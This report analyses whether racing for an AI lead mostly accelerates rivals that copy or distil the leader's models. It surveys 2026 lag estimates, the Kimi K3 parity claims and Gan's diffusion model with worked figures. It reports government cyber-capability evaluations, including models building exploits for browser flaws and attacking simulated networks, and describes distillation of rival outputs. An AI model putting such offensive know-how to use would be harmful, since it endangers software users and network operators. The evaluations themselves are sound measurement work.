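# Does racing for an AI lead mainly raise a frontier that rivals then copy?

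## The claim and the argument behind it

Many people in the American government and in AI companies think a developer or country they trust should stay ahead in artificial intelligence, so that one they fear does not lead. Some conclude that the trusted side should build faster. One objection is that this also speeds up the rival, which learns from what the leader does.

The Economist stated this objection plainly in October 2026, in an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted. It compared Chinese AI developers to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier speeds up and slows down with the boat, and may briefly go faster than it, but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses a cycling analogy instead, in which a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and keeps pace with far less effort. The analogies differ about what happens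 without a leader, since a cyclist can continue alone at a slower pace but a water-skier sinks. Much of the dispute is over which analogy is closer to the truth.

In this report, the frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is any developer or country behind it. The feared actor is whichever developer or country the racers want to keep from leading. Racing means developing AI faster than the leader would choose to if it had no rivals.

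### How a frontier model is made

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that take in and produce text, including computer code. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, had 685 billion weights and took up almost 700 gigabytes, according to Mint's *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world*. A model is therefore a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it.

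In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model predicts text, mostly from the internet, and the developer adjusts its weights whenever the prediction is off. This builds the model's basic abilities. A later stage, post-training, improves its performance on particular tasks. The main method is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts something with a checkable result, such as a hard mathematics problem, and the training process rewards success. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to find solutions by trial and error. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

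Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses to train and run models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a leading and a following country, divides the uses of compute into serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a company that uses more compute to make its models stronger has less for the other two.

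Outputs are what a user gets back from a model: answers, code, and sometimes the steps of its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. Many Chinese companies publish their weights, which makes their models open-weight. A rival with the weights has the model itself, while a rival with only the outputs has samples of its work and can train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*, says China is "in effect, stealing the weights" this way. The qualifier "in effect" is important because distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for compute, as noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits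 Times.

Still, the shift towards reinforcement learning helps imitators. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, American developers have no stronger model to imitate, so they pay for long trial and error, and their models' outputs then show the resulting skills. A follower can learn from these worked solutions without repeating the trial and error.

### The case for racing

The argument has a history in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the commission's lasting influence on policy and on the choice of officials. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, until recently President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that America is only six to nine months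 ahead, so "every month counts".

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives one of the fuller arguments that a lead is worth having. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it isn't neutral, but its reasons deserve an answer on their merits.

One reason to seek a lead is that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the norms for its use. Anthropic would rather elected governments set those norms than the Chinese Communist Party, which already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. Another reason is the power that such AI confers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, can find flaws in software and chain them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Advanced models may also speed up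 research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, which would extend a lead in AI to other fields. A lead matters more if one expects AI to become very capable, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concedes before arguing that safety rules would set America back only a little.

The remaining reason for seeking a lead is time. When rivals are close, Anthropic expects companies to test their models less before release and governments to be reluctant to regulate. A leader well in front can slow down without losing its place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to have the largest lead possible because it gives them "the breathing room we need", in a passage that Qian quotes. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. That is awkward for this part of the case, because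 the extra time is only useful if the leader slows down at some point.

All of these are reasons to want a lead, and a leader can lengthen its lead by developing AI faster or by slowing the follower down. The objection is to developing AI faster. Anthropic mainly asks for measures that slow the follower, through tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

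### The objection in steps

Two American law professors state it outright. "Racing ahead often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind", write Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, because others copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI knowledge so quickly. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Followers stay close to the frontier.
2. Much of their progress comes from the leader's advances.
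3. Extra speed by the leader therefore passes to the follower more than it lengthens the lead.
4. What passes includes the capabilities that made the rival feared.

Conclusion: racing mainly brings forward the date at which the feared actor has those capabilities.

Gan splits a follower's progress into the two parts that premise 2 requires: own research, which the follower would do without anything from the leader, and diffusion, which comes from the leader's advances through any channel.

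The argument depends mostly on premise 3, but the conclusion after its "therefore" does not automatically follow. A follower might owe the leader most of what it knows and still fall behind when the leader accelerates, for instance because it can absorb new methods only so fast. Suppose the leader, at its ordinary pace, would reach some dangerous capability in January 2030 and the follower in July 2030. The leader races and arrives a year early, in January 2029. A follower that depends wholly on its own research still arrives in July 2030, so the lead grows from six months to eighteen. A follower that trails by six months whatever the leader does arrives in July 2029, so the lead stays at six months. If the follower arrives in January 2030, the lead grows by six months, but the feared actor also gets the capability six months earlier.

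Suppose racing moves the leader forward by *T* months and the follower forward by *pT* months, so that the lead grows by (1 − *p*)*T*. The weak claim, that some of each advance also benefits the follower, requires *p* to be above zero. The strong claim, that racing gains little or no lead, requires *p* to be close to one. Premise 3 falls between them and requires *p* to be above one half. Arbel and Tokson at times suggest that *p* is above one, which would mean that racing shrinks the lead. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. They argue that o1 shifted the competition from chips, where America was far ahead, to algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate.

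The weak claim is hard to deny, but racing can still be justified if it is true. With *p* at 0.3, a year gained by the leader still adds more than eight months to its lead. Racing would be pointless as a way to extend the lead only if something close to the strong claim were true.

The conclusion is about when each side gets the capability, but much of the case for racing is about who gets it first. If both sides get it a year sooner, that is a loss for someone who fears the rival having it at all, or who wants more years of safety research before anyone has it, but not for someone who fears only that the rival will get there first.

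### What would test the premises

The easiest part of the argument to check is that followers stay close. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models trailed American ones by several months or more. The useful evidence is a lag that stays short over years, especially when the leader speeds up. Lags are usually measured from public release, but ChinaTalk points out that American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one.

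Two developers may be close because they read the same research and hire from the same universities, so closeness does not show copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: find better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the last two count towards premise 2. There is real evidence that Chinese developers also do their own research. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which argues overall that Chinese AI depends on American innovation, credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on efficient models. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, says the gains of its Kimi K3 model came from changes in architecture, not distillation. It would help to know what proportion of a given release derives from the leader's public models. The newsletter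 essay *America First* includes this proportion in a list of AI metrics it would like to have, and says that its own case for dependence is speculative.

Cutting a follower off would be more informative, and something like this began in late 2026. American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and from 19 November a Commerce Department rule restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad to Chinese firms. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the president of Tencent, a Chinese technology group, expects slower training and delayed updates. Because both cuts came at about the same time, their effects are hard to separate. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports a way to do so, which Chan suggested in a written reply to the broadcaster Voice of America. The loss of outputs should slow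 post-training and therefore interim releases, while the loss of chips should hit the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A delay caused by missing chips would be weak evidence for premise 2, because Chinese developers' heavy dependence on American chips ties them to American suppliers and export rules, not to how fast OpenAI trains its next model.

Testing premise 3 requires a change in the leader's speed, whether a slowdown or a speedup, and a record of what the follower did next. ChinaTalk describes a common intuition that if America slows, China will carry on at about the same rate until it leads, which amounts to setting *p* at zero. The article concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. *America First* observes that the same people sometimes argue both that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese progress comes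 from copying American models. Those views are consistent only if China's own research would be enough to carry it past America, or if *p* is high today but can be lowered by closing the leaks. Anthropic's position is roughly the second.

Not every technology has a high *p*. Arbel and Tokson themselves name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, as fields where leads have lasted for decades. They attribute this to industrial capacity, capital and manufacturing know-how that published papers don't convey.

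Premise 4 should be tested on particular abilities, because a follower can match the leader on a general index and still lack the skill that made people fear the leader's model. Distillation tends to carry over selected skills. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers have drawn most on American models for autonomous coding, and are closest to the frontier there. This is worrying because autonomous coding is also the skill behind automated AI research and attacks on software. 80,000 Hours tells its audience to expect whatever worries them about the strongest American models to appear in Chinese models about six months later. But a country needs more than the model to gain power from it. Using it on a large scale takes compute, which China lacks, and putting it to work in factories and weapons takes an industrial base, where Astral Codex Ten thinks China has the advantage.

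### Rivals in the same country

The four premises do not require the rival to be a foreign state. Someone who trusts one American company and fears another can make the same case for racing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, after warning of authoritarian governments, wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Rivalry between companies may even better describe what motivates developers day to day. Sihao Huang guessed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an average engineer at Google DeepMind thinks less about Chinese benchmark scores than about Anthropic and OpenAI.

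Leakage is probably greater between domestic rivals than across borders, because staff can change employers without leaving the country and export controls don't keep chips from domestic followers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, built on it and took the lead in generative AI from Google. Arbel and Tokson use this example to show how quickly published knowledge spreads. It fits the water-skier analogy poorly, since OpenAI overtook the company it was following.

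## What a lead is and how large it was in 2026

Premise 1 is that followers stay close to the frontier. Whether this is true depends on the unit used to measure the lead. People use test points, months and percentages, and a lead can shrink in one unit while it grows in another.

### Three measures of a lead

The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on some capability scale at a given date. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving today.

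Suppose a leader gains one point a month on some test during 2025 and two points a month during 2026, and a follower's score always matches the leader's from six months earlier. At the end of 2025 the follower is six points behind. At the end of June 2026 it is twelve points behind, because the leader has gained twelve points in the past six months. The capability gap has doubled while the calendar lag has stayed at six months.

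Suppose the leader stops at the end of June 2026. The follower draws level in six months if it can repeat the leader's last twelve points at the leader's pace. If it gains only one point a month once the leader has nothing new for it to learn from, it needs a year. Gan uses similar figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposes a calendar lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve months. A leader needs to know the catch-up time to judge how long it could pause without losing its lead, but nobody can observe it while the leader keeps moving.

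Real models show the same divergence. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) compared it with American models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many hard tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Z.ai was a little over three months behind in time and nine points behind in capability, because American developers had gained most of those nine points within the three months. Another blogger, thezvi, made the same point in *On Kimi K3* about a Chinese model released a month later, writing that it was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

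### Estimates in months

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. Epoch calculated how far the best open-weight model trailed the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, counting back to the last date when the frontier was no better than that model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in Epoch's earlier calculation for January 2023 to October 2025.

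The four-month lag depends on a generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher best-estimate score. The average capability gap was eight points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

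Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open-weight or not, have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Two government bodies ran their own tests. One, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Its method, which comes from school examinations, assumes that a model *i* with ability θ*ᵢ* solves a task *j* of difficulty δ*ⱼ* with probability σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which lets it compare models across nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro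 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times V4 Pro's odds. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The gap was smaller in hacking, where GLM-5.2 resembled a four-month-old model.

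Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its results on a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to work that takes an expert with ten years' experience. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 on this test, although Opus 4.5 was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it used few such networks. Overall, it put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

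AISI cautions that its comparison covers American progress only up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2's results don't show whether followers will match them. The newest measurement suggests a longer lag. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability, in a summary listed in its *Open-weight models*. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so comparing their figures can't establish that the lag grew over the summer.

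The estimates from the last weeks of 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours says that across dozens of tests China's best models do about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a late-November article in Tom's Hardware, says the lead could be nine months if losing access to chips and to American models' outputs slows Chinese developers. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That 18-point gap is twice the one in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, and Chinese models did badly on some of the tests it added.

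| Source | Followers | Tests | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months; 6 on the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese, since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
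| AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Kimi K3 and the claims of parity

The strongest evidence that China had caught up was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that visitors see, on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 placed ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at a 40% lower cost. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* adds that K3 was also at the frontier in writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise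 Institute, a think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. The article's headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

A week after the release, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also asked K3 to build working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which GLM-5.2's average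 of 11 steps had given little reason to expect a month earlier.

Both sets of results can be right, since building web pages and breaking into networks are different skills. Thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He thought Moonshot was closer in post-training than in pre-training, which would fit a model that does especially well on selected tasks.

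### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train their models for public tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's results put it eight months behind. Much of the difference arises because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included some that are not public. On public mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

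Public benchmarks generally seem to understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that they understate it by almost a factor of two. It also describes how tests with secret questions may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may lower the scores. CAISI guarded against this by running the models on cloud servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results.

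CAISI and Epoch could agree completely about V4 Pro's abilities and still publish figures three months apart, because they count months differently. CAISI's figure of eight months matches the time since GPT-5 came out. Epoch instead counts from the last date on which the frontier was no better than the follower. On Epoch's scores, the next clear step past GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, so a model that equalled GPT-5 in late April 2026 would be about five months behind by Epoch's rule.

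Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Epoch's three-month figure covers years in which the American company Meta and the French company Mistral also published weights, so it partly measures how fast they followed. Some Chinese models also have no public weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, which customers can use only through a server. By spring 2026 the distinction had little effect on the scores, because Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 was at least as strong as Alibaba's best model. The remaining difference between four months and seven came mostly from the counting rule and from averaging over different years.

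Price also complicates comparisons between models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, describes a test in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Fable 5 cost $48.99, while OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max at $4.08. The test shows why a business might consider the Chinese models equal or better, and in that sense they had caught up, but a task that nearly every model can do can't show which is most capable. Price and capability are also hard to separate because a model usually does better when it can produce more text before it answers, which raises the cost. K3's published scores come from its maximum effort, which, according to thezvi, typically takes far more text than Fable or Sol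 use on similar tasks.

The lead looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* reported a gap of 2.7% in Arena scores. Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

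A percentage gap between two ratings is close to meaningless, because the zero point is arbitrary. V4 Pro's 800 points on CAISI's scale are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce that shortfall to 20% without changing anything about the models. Arena's ratings have the same problem. If the leading models stand near 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, and the usual formula implies that voters would prefer the leader's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That preference is real but small, and it reflects what people like to read, which may have little to do with whether a model can find flaws in a browser. Percentages of tasks solved have a true zero, but the gaps between models shrink as a test becomes too easy for all of them.

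Qian observes that talk of China catching up often rests on its electricity supply, its engineers or the popularity of its open-weight models, rather than on tests of models. Some of these may matter in a long competition, but none measures a lead at the frontier.

### Models held back from release

The table dates each model from its release, although its developer had it earlier. The true lag equals the public lag, plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower holds its own back.

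The leader can take a long time to release a model, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to a public lag of six or seven months. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In CAISI's tests, it scored 80% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 61%. A comparison limited to publicly available models would have missed that difference.

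The public lag also changes when the leader delays its releases for more or less time, even if the same side stays ahead. If American companies start testing finished models for six months before release, Chinese models will appear to catch up by six months, even if research on both sides continues as before. The American lead will appear to jump back up when the withheld models come out.

If a Chinese developer kept its best model for its own use, perhaps because its government wanted it to, the error would reverse and the public lag would overstate the true one. Smaller delays of this kind already occur with open weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to users on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so measuring the lag to that date instead adds eleven days.

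Secrecy also affects rivals in the same country. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of companies that agree to slow down, assumes that a company's internal progress becomes visible to rivals only when it deploys a model. A longer delay before deployment lets the company build a larger lead before the others respond, so it stands to gain more from breaking the agreement. A gap of a few weeks between two American companies' public models is therefore weak evidence that neither is far ahead in private.

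### The lead among American companies

The American lead over China belongs to whichever American company is ahead at the time, and that company changes often. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

In the scores Epoch published in May 2026, OpenAI led with GPT-5 from August 2025. Google passed it on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro and lost the lead 23 days later to GPT-5.2. Google retook the lead on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it two weeks later. The margins were mostly about a point, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges span roughly ten, so the exact order at any date means little. The leading companies were probably about equal for most of that time, with new releases determining which was nominally first.

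A trusted company racing against a feared American one therefore starts with a lead of weeks, while the United States as a whole has a lead of months over China. The small gaps between American companies also make the national lead more secure than any one company's. If OpenAI had released nothing in the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would still have scored about five points above the best Chinese model on Epoch's index.

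### Whether followers are close

Measured in time, premise 1 is well supported. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose by more than 30 points on Epoch's index, and Epoch never found Chinese models more than 14 months behind. The premise is even better supported for American rivals, at least for released models. But the Chinese lag never fell below four months on this index, which counts against claims that China has already caught up.

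Whether a seven-month lead is small depends on what the lead is for. It is about half of the 12 months that Anthropic hopes for at a minimum. AISI regards four to seven months as a short time for network defenders to prepare before similar tools become available without safeguards. But a follower seven months behind can lack the ability that people fear, as Kimi K3 did when it failed to gain full control through any of the 41 browser flaws. If progress speeds up, a seven-month gap will cover more such abilities.

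## How a leader's speed affects a follower that copies

Premise 3, that a leader's extra speed passes mostly to the follower, is hard to check because we can't observe what the follower would have done if the leader had moved at a different speed. A model can't provide that evidence, but it can show which facts the premise depends on. The model in Gan is short enough to work through in full. A longer version has accelerating progress, but the version with constant speeds already contains the main results.

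### The progress equation

The follower advances each month by

*a* + δ*G*

where *a* is its own research, *G* is the capability gap and δ is the diffusion rate, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Take a follower that trails by 10 points, gains half a point a month from its own research and has a δ of 0.1. Diffusion adds one point a month, so its speed is 1.5 points a month. At a gap of 5 points, diffusion would add only half a point, because there would be less left to copy.

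If the leader advances at speed *v*, the gap changes each month by

*v* − *a* − δ*G*

When the gap is small, the leader pulls away. When it is large, the follower gains on the leader. The two effects cancel at the resting gap:

*G*\* = (*v* − *a*)/δ

At this gap the follower's speed is *a* + (*v* − *a*), which equals *v*. So a follower whose own research is slow still ends up moving as fast as the leader. In the example, a leader moving at 1.5 points a month stays 10 points ahead. If it speeds up to 2 points a month, the gap widens, which gives the follower more to copy. The gap stops growing at 15 points, when the follower is also moving at 2 points a month.

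Because the leader covers *v* points a month, dividing the resting gap by *v* gives the calendar lag in months:

lag = (1 − *a*/*v*)/δ

The term in brackets is never more than one, so the lag cannot exceed 1/δ. This limit is the mathematical form of the strong claim. If δ is 0.1, no leader stays more than ten months ahead, however fast it goes.

The catch-up time behaves differently. If the leader stops, the follower closes the gap quickly at first and then more slowly as it runs out of things to copy, and it covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research. Gan shows that closing a gap *G* takes ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months, where ln is the natural logarithm. From the resting gap this simplifies to

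catch-up time = ln(*v*/*a*)/δ

The catch-up time has no upper limit, because each doubling of the leader's speed adds a fixed ln 2/δ months. It is also longer than the lag whenever the follower copies at all, so a leader could pause for longer than its measured lead suggests before the follower catches up.

The same equation shows when a follower overtakes the leader. As the gap approaches zero, the follower has nothing left to copy and moves at *a*. A leader whose speed is at least *a* therefore stays in front. If the leader moves slower than *a* for long enough, the follower passes it.

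### A worked example

Gan uses a calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. The catch-up time is twice the lag only if *v* is about 4.9 times *a*, so the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's speed. The diffusion rate is then ln 4.9/12, or about 0.133 a month. About 20% of the follower's progress comes from its own research and 80% from diffusion. At this diffusion rate, the lag cannot exceed 7.5 months, and it is already six.

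The table applies the formulas to other speeds and gives the gap in months of the leader's ordinary progress. Its figures, and those in the rest of this example, are this report's calculations from Gan's equations, except where the text credits a figure to Gan.

| Leader's speed | Resting gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of ordinary | 0.4 | 1.4 months | 1.6 months |
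| Half | 2.2 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Ordinary | 6.0 | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Double | 13.5 | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |
| Quadruple | 28.6 | 7.1 months | 22.4 months |

Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the capability gap but adds less than a month to the lag. For example, the leader might ordinarily reach some capability in 24 months and the follower in 30. If the leader doubles its speed today and keeps it up, it gets there in 12 months and the follower in about 18.4. The leader arrives 12 months sooner and the follower about 11.6 months sooner, so the lead at that capability grows by about two weeks, and *p*, the follower's gain as a share of the leader's, is about 0.96.

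For capabilities that are closer, the lead even shrinks. If the leader would have reached a capability in 6 months and the follower in 12, they now reach it in 3 and 8.6, which cuts the lead from 6 months to 5.6. This happens because the leader keeps racing after reaching that capability, and in the equation a follower learns faster from a leader that is further ahead. This is a possible mechanism for Arbel and Tokson's suggestion that racing can shrink a lead, if followers really do learn this way.

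What the leader does after racing also matters. If it races for a year and then stops at the level it would otherwise have reached in two, the follower draws level around month 28, about 16 months after the stop. If the leader takes the full two years to reach that level and then stops, the follower draws level in month 36, 12 months after the stop. Racing therefore brings the follower's arrival forward by almost eight months, so *p* is about 0.63, and lets the leader pause for four months longer. Under the equation, racing looks better for a leader that plans to pause later than for one that keeps racing, although the feared actor still gets the capability sooner.

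A short sprint has little lasting effect on the gap. After three months at double speed, the leader is 8.5 months of ordinary progress ahead instead of six. If it then returns to its old pace, the extra lead halves about every five months, and a year later the gap has shrunk to 6.5 months.

Doubling speed also takes much more compute. Gan's longer version assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability, and that a leader at full speed already puts half of its compute into making models stronger. Moving the other half into research, including every chip that serves customers, would raise its speed by about 41%. The resting lag would rise to 6.4 months and the catch-up time to 14.6 months.

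A leader that halves its speed keeps most of its lead. The follower's lag falls from 6 months to 4.5, and the follower doesn't overtake because half speed is still well above the threshold of about one-fifth. At a tenth of its old speed, the leader would be below the threshold, and the follower would pass it after about 16 months. But even a leader that stays ahead can lose most of its time to respond. At half speed, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 6.8, so a later pause would have to be much shorter.

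In Gan's longer version, the threshold is lower still. At the same date and capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace. Research in this version has such strongly diminishing returns to compute that the leader could cut its research from 50% of its compute to about 0.9% without being passed. Gan notes that a leader this close to the limit stays ahead but has almost no time to react to anything.

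### Where the inputs come from

Both inputs, a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for slowing American AI development. The proposal gives no calculation for either, and Gan describes them as judgements. A long catch-up time also helps the proposal's case, since it means America could safely slow down for a while.

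The tests in the previous section support a lag of about six months, but there is no comparable evidence for the twelve-month catch-up time, because no leader has stopped. The 80% figure depends on the difference between the two. If the catch-up time were eight months, then by the same arithmetic diffusion would account for about 45% of the follower's progress. If it were six months, equal to the lag, the share would be zero.

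Gan's calculation is also somewhat circular. The AI Futures Project expects catching up to take longer than the raw lead because it thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan then uses that long catch-up time to calculate a large share for diffusion. The 80% therefore mostly reflects the original belief and can't count as evidence for it.

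The diffusion share also depends on the lag. Gan repeats the calculation for both ends of the four-to-eight-month range, keeping the catch-up time at twelve months, and gets shares of 94% and 58%. The other columns extend Gan's calculation by arithmetic to a leader that doubles its speed.

| Lag today | Progress from diffusion | Ceiling on the lag | Lag at double speed | Catch-up time at double speed |
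|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 4.3 months | 4.1 months | 14.9 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 7.5 months | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 13.7 months | 10.9 months | 21.5 months |

Racing barely lengthens the lead if the lag is four months, but if the lag is eight months, doubling the leader's speed eventually adds almost three months. The published measurements disagree by well over the difference between six and eight months, so they don't yet show which row is right.

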